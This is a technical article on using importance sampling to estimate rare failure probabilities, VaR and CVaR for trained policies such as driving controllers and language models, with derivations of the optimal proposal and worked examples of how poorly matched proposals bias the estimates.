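# Importance Sampling for Estimating a Policy's Rare Failures and Tail Risk

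## The tail quantities to estimate and the cost of ordinary sampling

Importance sampling is a Monte Carlo method for estimating an average under one probability distribution from random samples of another. The tester samples from a distribution that produces the cases of interest often, then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the change in distribution. Studying rare events is a classic use of the method. A trained driving program, robot controller or language model may fail so rarely that a test of ordinary length shows no failures, and importance sampling is one of the main ways to estimate how often it fails.

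Suppose a driving program crashes only on icy bends, and one bend in 10,000 is icy. A tester who samples bends at random will spend nearly every run on dry road. If the tester instead makes half of the test bends icy, crashes occur far more often, and the tester counts each one as 1/5,000 of a crash because icy bends are 5,000 times more common in the test than on ordinary roads. The average of these weighted results estimates the crash rate on ordinary roads. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also produce an estimate with infinite variance.

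The idea comes from physics. By 1949, Gerald Goertzel at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and, separately, Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris were using early forms of it to study how particles move through matter. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) dates the first proposal to soon after standard Monte Carlo. The idea has since been applied to problems such as electrical blackouts and the insolvency of insurance companies.

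### Policies, scenarios and losses

The evaluation tests a fixed *policy*, a decision rule that turns observations into actions and is usually a trained neural network. Each complete run of the policy, called a *rollout*, has a random input $X$, called a *scenario*. The scenario might be a starting position, a sequence of wind gusts or, for a language model, the sampled output itself. Scenarios follow a *base distribution* $p$, the distribution to which the final estimate should apply. The *loss* $L$ scores how badly a rollout went, with higher values being worse.

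*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) uses two settings of this kind. In one, a policy drives a simulated car, the scenario is the shape of a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. In the other, a policy keeps a simulated humanoid standing, the scenario is the starting pose, and the rollout fails if the head drops below a set height. The same scenario can end in failure on one run and not on the next, because the agent and the environment may add randomness that the tester can neither observe nor control.

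Every quantity below depends on both the policy and the base distribution. A car, for example, has different crash rates on dry motorways and on mountain roads in January. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that testers can build their model of the disturbances from expert knowledge or from data. Either way, the model is an assumption, and more sampling will not correct it if it is wrong.

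### Failure probability, VaR and CVaR

The simplest tail quantity is the failure probability. Fix a threshold $c$ and call a rollout a failure if its loss exceeds $c$. Then

$$\mu = P(L > c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{L > c\}\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With a yes-or-no outcome there is no threshold to choose, and $\mu$ is just the chance of a "yes".

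Value at risk (VaR) turns the question round. The tester fixes a tail fraction $\alpha$, say 1 percent, and asks which loss no more than that fraction of rollouts will exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{t : P(L \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of rollouts. If losses vary continuously, it equals $\mathbb{E}[L \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)]$. For losses that come in lumps that expression can go wrong, and the safe definition is a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives as

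$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf_{t}\Big\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-t)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(L-t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it does not. The VaR is a value of $t$ that attains the minimum.

Suppose a policy loses 0 in 98 percent of rollouts, 10 in 1.5 percent and 100 in 0.5 percent, and any loss above 50 counts as a failure. The failure probability is then 0.005. With $\alpha$ at 1 percent, the VaR is the smallest loss that at least 99 percent of rollouts don't exceed. It is 10, because only 98 percent of rollouts lose 0 but 99.5 percent lose 10 or less. The CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1 percent of rollouts, which are the 0.5 percent that lose 100 and another 0.5 percent that lose 10, so it is 55. The formula gives the same value, $10 + (0.005 \times 90)/0.01 = 55$.

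The conditional average in this example is 32.5, because the condition $L \ge 10$ includes the worst 2 percent rather than the worst 1 percent. Such mismatches are common, since any finite set of test results has a discrete distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* treats discrete losses at length because models based on scenarios and finite samples are so common.

VaR carries no information about losses beyond the cutoff, a well-known weakness that *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) gives as a main reason for preferring CVaR in reinforcement learning. If the worst loss in the example rises from 100 to 10,000, the VaR stays at 10 and the failure probability does not change, but the CVaR rises from 55 to 5,005.

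CVaR can also mislead if the tail fraction is much larger than the failure probability. Suppose a policy loses 100 once in 100,000 rollouts and loses nothing otherwise. Its worst 1 percent of rollouts then contains one failure for every 999 harmless rollouts, so the 1 percent CVaR is only 0.1. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a version of this result, showing that once imperfect outcomes are rarer than the tail fraction, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. An evaluator who cares about one-in-100,000 failures needs a tail fraction of about that size, or should report the failure probability directly.

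Papers use different conventions, so their figures are easy to misread. In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, $\alpha$ is the confidence level, so 0.99 there corresponds to 0.01 here. Bourigault and colleagues score rollouts by return, where low is bad, so they look at the lower tail.

### Mean scores and deployment volume

The policy in the example has a mean loss of 0.65. So does a policy that has a loss of 1 in 65 percent of its rollouts and 0 in the rest, but the second policy never fails, and its 1 percent CVaR is 1. Mean loss would rank the two equally. Very rare failures barely change the mean. A loss of 100 once in 100,000 rollouts adds 0.001 to it, which is too little to detect above the sampling noise in a few thousand rollouts. For language models, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with comparable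 benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected failures after deployment.

Whether a small failure probability $\mu$ matters depends on how often people use the system, since the expected number of failures in $Q$ uses is $Q\mu$. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each, so the expected number is one a day. They equate this with the chance of at least one harmful output in a day, but that chance is about 63 percent, because some days will have more than one and others none. A test of 1,000 queries would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful output. The gap between testing and use is often wider. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues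 (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed use at billions a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) begin with the same mismatch in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* presents the expected failure count $Q\mu$ as a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. The assumption of fixed conditions matters more than independence. The expected count is $Q\mu$ even if failures come in clusters, provided each query still has failure probability $\mu$. But if users discover a failure and repeat it on purpose, the query distribution changes and the old $\mu$ no longer applies. The count also depends on the definition of failure. The same paper reports its results under three nested definitions, the narrowest covering only harmful outputs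 and the broadest adding non-refusals and gibberish.

### What plain Monte Carlo costs

Plain Monte Carlo draws $N$ scenarios from the base distribution, runs the policy in each and takes the share of failures, $\hat\mu$, as the estimate. Each rollout contributes a 1 or a 0 with mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu(1-\mu)$. For independent rollouts the variance of the average is therefore $\mu(1-\mu)/N$. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by the true value:

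$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}}.$$

Dividing by $\mu$ is essential. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 0.000001 but a relative error of 100%. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives this reason for measuring error relative to the tiny probability, and adds that plain Monte Carlo will most likely return exactly zero unless $N$ is huge.

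Setting the relative error to 10 percent and solving for $N$ gives $N = 100(1-\mu)/\mu$, or roughly $100/\mu$, the figure that Owen also gives.

| Failure probability | Runs for 10 percent relative error | Time at one run per second | Chance that 10,000 runs show no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 28 hours | under 0.01 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 million | 116 days | 90 percent |
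| 1 in 1 billion | about 100 billion | 3,200 years | 99.999 percent |

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed. A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, while four failures give a relative error of about 50 percent, regardless of how many runs finish without a failure. Estimates of VaR and CVaR also rely on few samples, because only about $\alpha N$ of the $N$ rollouts land in the tail.

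These are realistic rates for trained systems. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy on the four-legged robot Go2. At that rate, observing one failure takes about 2,800 rollouts on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000. A test of fifty rollouts would show a failure less than 2 percent of the time. The humanoid policy of Uesato and colleagues failed even less often, falling about once in 110,000 episodes. Plain Monte Carlo needed about 510,000 episodes to estimate that rate to within a factor of three 95 percent of the time. That is a loose standard, yet meeting it took more episodes than the policy's entire training, which used about 300,000.

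Many tests of a good policy end before the first failure, but they still give an upper bound on the failure probability $\mu$. The chance of no failure in $N$ independent runs is $(1-\mu)^N$, or about $e^{-N\mu}$, which drops to 5 percent when $N\mu = \ln 20 \approx 3$. Zero failures in $N$ runs therefore give a 95 percent upper bound of about $3/N$ on $\mu$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They credit it to Hanley and state it for more than 30 cases.

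The bound is often much weaker than a clean record suggests. A thousand queries without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, which at a million queries a day would mean 3,000 failures daily. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car maker that can tolerate one at-fault accident per 100 million miles, and put the minimum test at 100 million miles. A faultless test of that length shows that the accident rate is within the limit with only about 63 percent confidence. By the $3/N$ rule, 95 percent confidence takes 300 million miles. Clean records also cannot be used to rank policies. When the same group evaluated 50 versions of the humanoid policy by plain Monte Carlo, 36 had no failures during the test.

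The rule also requires scenarios drawn at random from the base distribution, so a thousand hand-picked scenarios without a failure give no such bound, even if they look difficult.

### Failure search and off-policy evaluation

When random sampling rarely produces failures, an obvious response is to search for them deliberately. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification is the search for any scenario that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failing scenario with the highest probability or density under the base distribution. Failure probability estimation is the task of estimating $\mu$, which they single out as important for acceptance and certification.

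Finding a failure barely narrows the possible values of $\mu$. Suppose a search finds a wet hairpin on which a car crashes nine times in ten. If the car meets that hairpin once in a thousand trips, the hairpin adds 0.0009 to the failure probability per trip. At once in a billion trips, it adds a millionth of that. The search result is the same in both cases. Even finding the most likely failure is not enough to estimate $\mu$, because a thousand less likely failures may have a higher total probability.

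The two aims also call for different sampling. Uesato and colleagues show that if someone knew the failure probability of every scenario, the quickest way to produce a failure would be to repeatedly run the scenario with the highest one. This would not work for estimating $\mu$, which requires samples from all the regions where failures occur, along with their probabilities under $p$. Search remains the right tool for debugging, and the failures it finds can help in designing a proposal distribution, the distribution from which an importance sampler draws its scenarios.

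Reinforcement learning also uses importance weights in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from a log of what an older policy did. The weights, which are ratios of the two policies' action probabilities, correct for the change of policy. Because the log already exists, reweighting cannot recover what would have followed an action that the older policy never took in a given state.

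Here the policy stays fixed, and the tester chooses the proposal distribution $q$ over scenarios before running anything. The weights $p/q$, where $p$ is the base distribution, correct for that choice. If the proposal is poor, the tester can change it and draw again. For language models, this method can look just like off-policy evaluation. When the scenario is the model's own sampled output, the proposal may be a second, altered model, and each weight is the original model's probability of a text divided by the altered model's probability of the same text. The difference is that the tester builds the altered model to produce failures, and the estimate still describes the original.

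## Weighting the samples and deriving the best proposal

An importance-sampling estimate is an average of weighted losses, in which scenario $x$ has the importance weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, its base density divided by its proposal density. Suppose for now that the scenario settles the outcome, so that every run of the policy in scenario $x$ has the same loss $L(x)$. The tester draws $N$ scenarios independently from $q$, runs the policy once in each and computes

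$$\hat\mu_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(X_i)\,L(X_i), \qquad X_i \sim q.$$

This estimates $\mu = \mathbb{E}_p[L(X)]$, the mean loss under the base distribution. If the tester scores a failure as 1 and anything else as 0, $\mu$ is the failure probability. In the earlier icy-bend example, the weight is 1/5,000 on an icy bend and about 2 on a dry one. The larger weight on dry bends does no harm because the car never crashes there, so those runs add zero.

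### Unbiasedness and the support condition

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible sets of draws is exactly $\mu$, whatever the number of draws. The proof takes one line, because the $q$ in the denominator of the weight cancels the $q$ that generates the scenarios:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(X)L(X)] = \int_{q>0} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,L(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int_{q>0} p(x)L(x)\,dx = \mu.$$

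The last step needs an assumption because the integral covers only the scenarios that $q$ can produce. The integral equals $\mu$ if $q(x) > 0$ wherever $p(x)L(x) \neq 0$, which is the support condition. For a failure probability, $q$ must be able to produce every failing scenario that can occur under $p$, but it may leave out scenarios that never fail.

If $q$ is zero on some of the failures, the estimate converges to the probability of the others, and drawing more samples doesn't correct it. Testers rarely know in advance where all the failures are, so Owen calls it a "safe harbour" to choose a $q$ that is positive wherever $p$ is. A tiny positive density is enough to make the estimate unbiased, but its variance can still be infinite.

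### Variance and the zero-variance proposal

Because the draws are independent, the variance of $\hat\mu_q$ is $\sigma_q^2/N$, where

$$\sigma_q^2 = \mathbb{E}_q[w^2L^2] - \mu^2 = \int \frac{(p(x)L(x))^2}{q(x)}\,dx - \mu^2 .$$

Only the second moment, $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2L^2]$, depends on the proposal. It also equals $\mathbb{E}_p[wL^2]$, an identity Owen recommends. For a failure probability, the second moment is therefore $\mu$ times the average weight of failures under $p$. In plain Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so the second moment is $\mu$. Importance sampling therefore has lower variance exactly when the average weight of those failures is below 1.

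The best proposal follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which implies that the mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean. Applied to $w|L|$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2L^2] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}_q[w|L|]\big)^2 = \big(\mathbb{E}_p|L|\big)^2 .$$

The right-hand side does not contain $q$, so no proposal can have a smaller second moment. The two sides are equal only if $w|L|$ has the same value for every draw, which requires

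$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,|L(x)|}{\mathbb{E}_p|L|} .$$

The best proposal thus draws each scenario in proportion to its base probability times the size of its loss. If the loss is never negative, the smallest second moment is $\mu^2$, so the variance is zero.

For a failure probability, the zero-variance proposal $q^*$ is the base distribution conditional on failure. Every draw from it fails and has weight $\mu$, so a single draw gives the exact answer. A loss that takes both signs, such as a negated reward, leaves some variance even under $q^*$. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) points out that the tester can split such a loss into its positive and negative parts and use a separate proposal for each, which reduces the variance to zero with two draws.

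Kahn and Mann (1957), in a RAND Corporation report also titled *Monte Carlo*, use a pair of dice to show how variance can be reduced to zero in stages. They estimate the chance that two dice total three, which is 1/18. They first load both dice so that a one and a two each come up a third of the time instead of a sixth. A total of three becomes four times as likely, so each one counts as 1/4. Loading the dice to show only ones and twos makes half of the throws succeed, and each success counts as 1/9. In the last version, the loading of the second die depends on the first die's result, so that it always shows a two after a one and a one after a two. Every throw now totals three and counts as 1/18, the exact answer. The variance of one throw, divided by the square of the true value, falls from 17 to 3.5, then to 1, and finally to 0.

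### The ideal proposal as a target

A tester can't use the zero-variance proposal directly, because the weight of every draw is $\mu$, which the test is supposed to estimate. Drawing from the proposal is just as hard. The obvious way to sample failures in their natural proportions is to run the policy under $p$ until it fails, which takes about $1/\mu$ runs per draw. Kahn and Mann note that a zero-variance scheme always exists, but that finding the right bias takes at least as much computation as the original problem.

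The ideal proposal is still useful as a target. When the loss is never negative, dividing the variance by $\mu^2$ gives

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\mu^2} = \int \frac{(q^*(x)-q(x))^2}{q(x)}\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\!\left[\frac{q^*(X)}{q(X)}\right] - 1 .$$

This is the relative variance per draw, and dividing it by $N$ gives the square of the relative error. It depends on how far $q$ is from $q^*$, but not separately on how rare failures are. If $q$ gives every failing scenario at least a tenth of the density that $q^*$ gives it, the ratio $q^*/q$ is at most 10 and the relative variance is at most 9, so 900 draws are enough for a relative error of 10 percent. That holds whether the policy fails once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. Plain Monte Carlo has a high relative variance because $p$ gives failing scenarios only $\mu$ times the density that $q^*$ gives them.

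Because $q$ is in the denominator, giving a failing scenario a tenth of its ideal density increases the variance much more than giving it ten times the ideal, provided that enough density remains for the others. Elvira and Martino use this asymmetry to explain why practitioners usually spread a proposal more widely than their best guess suggests.

The ideal proposal also depends on the quantity being estimated. Kahn and Mann warn that sampling designed to estimate how many particles penetrate a shield will be very poor for estimating how many bounce back. Similarly, test drives concentrated on crashes are a poor basis for estimating the average journey time. A tester who needs both figures may do better with two separate tests.

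All of this assumes the tester can compute $p/q$ exactly. If one of the densities is known only up to a constant factor, the tester can divide the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights, a variant called self-normalized importance sampling. It has a small bias and a different best proposal, which Owen gives as proportional to $p|L-\mu|$. For a rare failure, that proposal puts half of the draws on failures. The estimator's relative variance per draw cannot fall below about 4 when failures are rare, so a 10 percent relative error takes at least about 400 draws.

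### A Gaussian example

A one-dimensional case shows how much a rough approximation to $q^*$ can save. Let the scenario be a single number $X$ with a standard normal distribution, for example the strength of a gust on a standardized scale, and let the policy fail when $X$ exceeds 4. The failure probability is about $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, or 1 in 31,600. As a proposal, take a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on the failure threshold, $N(4,1)$. The weight is

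$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x},$$

and, with $\varphi$ for the standard normal density and $Z$ for a standard normal variable, the second moment is

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[w(X)\mathbf{1}\{X>4\}\big] = \int_4^\infty e^{8-4x}\varphi(x)\,dx = e^{16}\int_4^\infty \varphi(x+4)\,dx = e^{16}\,P(Z>8).$$

This is about $5.53 \times 10^{-9}$, which is 5.5 times $\mu^2$, so the relative variance per draw is about 4.5. For plain Monte Carlo it is $(1-\mu)/\mu$, or about 31,600. Reaching a relative error of 10 percent therefore takes about 450 draws instead of 3.2 million.

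The same calculation for a proposal centred on $\theta$ gives a second moment of $e^{\theta^2}P(Z > 4+\theta)$, so the effect of moving the centre is easy to tabulate.

| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Relative variance per draw | Draws for 10 percent relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.003 percent | 31,600 | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3 percent | 53 | 5,300 |
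| 3 | 16 percent | 9.3 | 930 |
| 4 | 50 percent | 4.5 | 450 |
| 5 | 84 percent | 7.1 | 710 |
| 6 | 98 percent | 32 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997 percent | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

The best centre is about 4.12, but it only lowers the relative variance from 4.51 to 4.47. Moving the centre well past the threshold raises the variance, even though it produces more failures. Under the base distribution, failures cluster just above 4, with an average of 4.23. Almost every sample from a proposal centred on 8 is a failure, but few land near 4, where most of the failure probability is. A high failure rate in testing therefore doesn't show that a proposal is good.

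Half of the draws from $N(4,1)$ fall below 4 and contribute nothing. *Importance sampling*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Arizona, avoids this by drawing from an exponential distribution with mean 1, shifted to start at 4. The relative variance of a single draw is then about 1.5. Owen suggests a mean of 1/4 instead, which makes the exponential fall off at nearly the same rate as the normal density just above 4. This reduces the relative variance to about 0.01, so a single draw has a relative error of about 10 percent.

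Both exponentials have zero density below 4. The support condition allows this because no failure occurs there. But starting the proposal at 4 requires knowing exactly where failures begin, and a tester of a trained policy does not know that. If failures began at 3.9, either exponential would miss every failure between 3.9 and 4.

### Outcomes that stay random

If the agent or the environment adds randomness during the run, the scenario no longer determines the outcome. Let $f(x)$ be the chance of failure in scenario $x$, so that $\mu = \mathbb{E}_p[f(X)]$. The estimator averages $w(X)C$, where $C$ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if not. It remains unbiased as long as $q$ is positive wherever $pf$ is.

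The best proposal, however, is different. Since $C$ is 0 or 1, $C^2 = C$, and its average in scenario $x$ is $f(x)$. The second moment is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2C] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(w\sqrt{f})^2\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}_p\sqrt{f}\,\big)^2 ,$$

again by Cauchy-Schwarz, with equality when $q$ is proportional to $p\sqrt{f}$. Uesato and colleagues prove this square-root rule for testing reinforcement-learning agents. If every scenario either always fails or never does, $\sqrt{f} = f$ and the rule gives the zero-variance proposal again. Otherwise some variance remains even with perfect knowledge of $f$, because choosing scenarios does nothing about randomness that arises during the run.

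The square root appears because the best proposal depends on the standard deviation of each scenario's yes-or-no outcome, which is about $\sqrt{f}$ when $f$ is small. A scenario that fails once in 10,000 runs is a hundred times less likely to fail than one that fails once in 100, but the standard deviation of its outcome is only ten times smaller.

It is tempting to sample in proportion to $pf$ instead, since this is the distribution of failures under $p$. Consider a proposal proportional to $pf^a$ for some exponent $a$ between 0 and 1. The weight is $\mathbb{E}_p[f^a]/f^a$, so the second moment is

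$$\mathbb{E}_p[wf] = \mathbb{E}_p[f^a]\;\mathbb{E}_p[f^{1-a}] .$$

This second moment stays the same when $a$ and $1-a$ are swapped, and it is smallest at $a = 1/2$. At $a = 0$ the proposal is plain Monte Carlo and the second moment is $\mu$. If every scenario has some chance of failing, the second moment is also $\mu$ at $a = 1$, so sampling in proportion to $pf$ does no better than plain Monte Carlo, even though it requires knowing every scenario's failure chance. If some scenarios can never fail, sampling in proportion to $pf$ skips them, and the second moment falls to $\mu$ times the base probability of drawing a scenario that can fail.

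Suppose that 99 percent of scenarios are ordinary, with a failure chance of 0.0001, and 1 percent are risky, with a failure chance of 0.04. The overall failure probability is 0.000499, and risky scenarios account for 80 percent of it. The square-root rule allocates draws in proportion to $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ for ordinary scenarios and $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$ for risky ones, so risky scenarios should receive about 17 percent of the draws. This reduces the second moment by a factor of about 3.5, from 0.000499 to $0.0119^2 \approx 0.000142$.

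With that split, a relative error of 10 percent takes about 57,000 runs, compared with 200,000 for plain Monte Carlo. An even split takes 82,000. If the risky class gets 80 percent of the draws, which is its share of the failures, the number of runs rises back to 200,000, and at 95 percent it reaches 790,000. The ordinary class produces a fifth of all failures, but ordinary scenarios fail only once in 10,000 runs, and the tester cannot raise that rate. If the tester runs few ordinary scenarios, the estimate will depend on one or two failures with large weights.

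The 3.5-fold gain is far smaller than the 7,000-fold gain in the Gaussian example, where the scenario determined the outcome. A tester who can control the random numbers used during a run, such as the sensor noise or the policy's own sampled actions, may be able to get a larger gain by making them part of the scenario. Fixing the scenario then fixes the outcome, so the target is again the zero-variance proposal. The drawback is that the scenario has many more dimensions. Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, study a wind-turbine simulator that uses over 8 million random variables in each run to generate the wind, and they do not change how those variables are sampled.

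### Using an estimate of the failure chance

In practice the tester has only an estimate of $f$, perhaps from a trained predictor. Uesato and colleagues sample from the resulting proposal by rejection. They draw a scenario from $p$, keep it with probability $\sqrt{f}$ and otherwise draw again. This takes little computation because the policy runs only in the scenarios they keep. The weight also depends on the constant $\mathbb{E}_p\sqrt{f}$, which they estimate from many scenarios without running the policy.

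They also let the tester change the exponent, and suggest a larger one if the predictor overestimates $f$ and a smaller one if it underestimates $f$. If $f$ is correct, a moderate change does little harm. In the two-class example, an exponent of 1/4 or 3/4 still reduces the second moment 2.6-fold, compared with 3.5-fold for the square root.

For losses that are not just 0 or 1, Uesato and colleagues describe the best proposal as an open question. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, had already answered it. The best proposal is proportional to

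$$p(x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[L^2 \mid X = x]} ,$$

where the average is over repeated runs in the same scenario. The square-root rule is the special case in which $L$ is 0 or 1. The formula favours scenarios with erratic losses over scenarios with steady ones. Suppose one scenario always has a loss of 1, and another, equally common, has a loss of 100 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. Their mean losses are the same, but the second should receive ten times as many draws.

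Chen and Choe cite a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall, *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, for the special case in which outcomes are not random and the variance can reach zero. For random outcomes, *Optimal budget allocation for stochastic simulation with importance sampling* (2022) credits Choe and colleagues with a 2015 method that chooses both the proposal and the number of repeated runs in each scenario.

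Cao and Choe give the formulas for that method. With $n$ runs in total, the tester draws scenarios in proportion to $p\sqrt{f(1-f)/n + f^2}$ and runs each one a number of times proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(1-f)}{1+(n-1)f}} .$$

The two formulas together agree with the square-root rule when $f$ is small, if one counts runs instead of scenarios. The first formula alone is close to $pf$ when $f$ is well above $1/n$, but multiplying it by the second gives $p\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which for small $f$ is almost the same as $p\sqrt{f}$. In the two-class example with 10,000 runs, about 74 percent of the distinct scenarios would be risky, but each ordinary scenario would have about 14 times as many runs as each risky one, so the risky class would get between 16 and 17 percent of all runs, nearly the same share as before.

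For a given proposal and total number of runs, drawing a new scenario for every run never gives a higher variance than repeating each scenario an equal number of times, because repeats average out only the randomness within a scenario. Repeats make most sense when setting up a new scenario is expensive, as it would be on a physical test track.

When there is no estimate of $f$, Chen and Choe use part of the budget for a pilot. They run the simulator on scenarios from an initial proposal and fit a regression that predicts the squared loss from the scenario. They then draw the remaining scenarios from the best proposal implied by that fit and pool both stages in the final estimate. If the regression model has the right form, the best pilot size grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, so a budget 1,000 times larger needs a pilot only 100 times larger.

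This works only if the pilot contains failures. If it has none, the squared losses are all zero and the regression has nothing to fit. If it has only a few, the regression may greatly underestimate the failure probability in some region, and the second stage will then rarely sample the failures there.

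## How a badly matched proposal ruins the estimate

A proposal fitted to a handful of failures often gives too little probability to some region where the policy fails under the base distribution. This is called *under-coverage*. The estimator is still unbiased if that probability is above zero, but almost every run can give an estimate far from the true value. The examples below use standard normal base distributions so that we can calculate the size of each error.

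### Tails that are too thin

Take the earlier case in which the policy fails when $X$ exceeds 4, with $\mu \approx 3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, and narrow the proposal from $N(4,1)$ to $N(4, 0.5^2)$. Half of the draws still fail, and they now lie closer to 4, where most of the failure probability is. The variance is nevertheless infinite. For a proposal $N(\theta, s^2)$, the integrand of the second moment is

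$$\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-x^2 + \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

and the coefficient of $x^2$ in the exponent is $1/(2s^2) - 1$. If $s^2$ is below one half, the coefficient is positive, the integrand grows without limit as $x$ increases, and the integral is infinite. The proposal variance must therefore exceed one half. (At exactly one half the answer depends on the centre. It is finite for a centre of 4 and infinite for a centre of 0, the case that Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, use as their example.) In several dimensions the same rule applies in every direction: Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a closed formula for reweighting one normal distribution to another, and it is finite only if the proposal has more than half of the target's variance in each direction.

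An infinite variance is not always harmful. With $N(4, 0.5^2)$ the exponent is $(x-8)^2 - 32$, which falls until $x = 8$ and returns to its value at 4 only at $x = 12$. That point is 16 standard deviations above the centre of the proposal, and a draw exceeds it with probability about $6 \times 10^{-58}$. Cutting the integral off anywhere between 6 and 10 gives a relative variance per draw of about 1.9. A run of 10,000 draws therefore has a typical error of about 1.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for $N(4,1)$, which gives a finite variance.

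With a narrower proposal, $N(4, 0.05^2)$, 99.7 percent of runs of 10,000 draws contain nothing above 4.25. A third of the failure probability lies above 4.25, so the estimates from those runs are usually at least a third too low.

Testers can arrive at such a proposal by imitating the zero-variance proposal in an obvious way, with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance as the failures. For failures above 4 that is about $N(4.23, 0.22^2)$, whose variance of 0.047 is less than a tenth of what is needed. Li and colleagues explain that just past a threshold, the failures thin out like an exponential distribution, and a normal distribution of the same width has a much thinner tail. They repeatedly ran a sampler fitted in this way and two other samplers on a simulated random process. The fitted sampler's estimated error was usually small but occasionally very large, while the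 other two were consistent from run to run.

### A missed failure region

If the policy instead fails when $|X|$ exceeds 4, for example because a strong gust from either side tips a drone over, the failure probability doubles to $6.33 \times 10^{-5}$. A tester who knows only about gusts from the right uses $N(4,1)$, which meets the support condition because its density is positive everywhere.

A draw from this proposal lands below $-4$ with probability $P(Z > 8)$, about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, so 10,000 draws will in practice never include one. The estimate settles near $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, half of the true value, with an apparent standard error of about 2 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$, and the true value is 47 standard errors from the estimate. With a million draws, the interval would be ten times narrower but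 still centered near the same wrong value.

The true variance is finite but enormous. Failures on the left add

$$\int_{-\infty}^{-4} e^{8-4x}\varphi(x)\,dx = e^{16}\,P(Z<0) = \tfrac12 e^{16} \approx 4.4 \text{ million}$$

to the second moment, whereas plain Monte Carlo has a variance per draw of only 0.00006. By this measure the proposal is 70 billion times worse than no proposal at all. It also gets worse as the failure gets rarer, as the table shows for a threshold $c$ and a proposal $N(c,1)$.

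| Policy fails if $\lvert X\rvert$ exceeds | Variance per draw, plain Monte Carlo | Variance per draw, proposal $N(c,1)$ | Chance that a draw lands in the missed region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.043 | 27 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 4,100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 4 | 0.000063 | 4.4 million | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 5 | 0.0000006 | 36 billion | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ |

### Proposals from large-deviations theory

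Exponential tilting, a standard recipe, would produce the proposal $N(4,1)$. Large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly an event's probability falls as the event becomes rarer, identifies the most likely way for the event to happen. Exponential tilting moves the centre of the proposal to that point, and it works well if failures cluster around a single such point. Li and colleagues show that, under conditions of this kind, the number of samples needed grows only as a small power of the rarity parameter while the failure probability shrinks exponentially.

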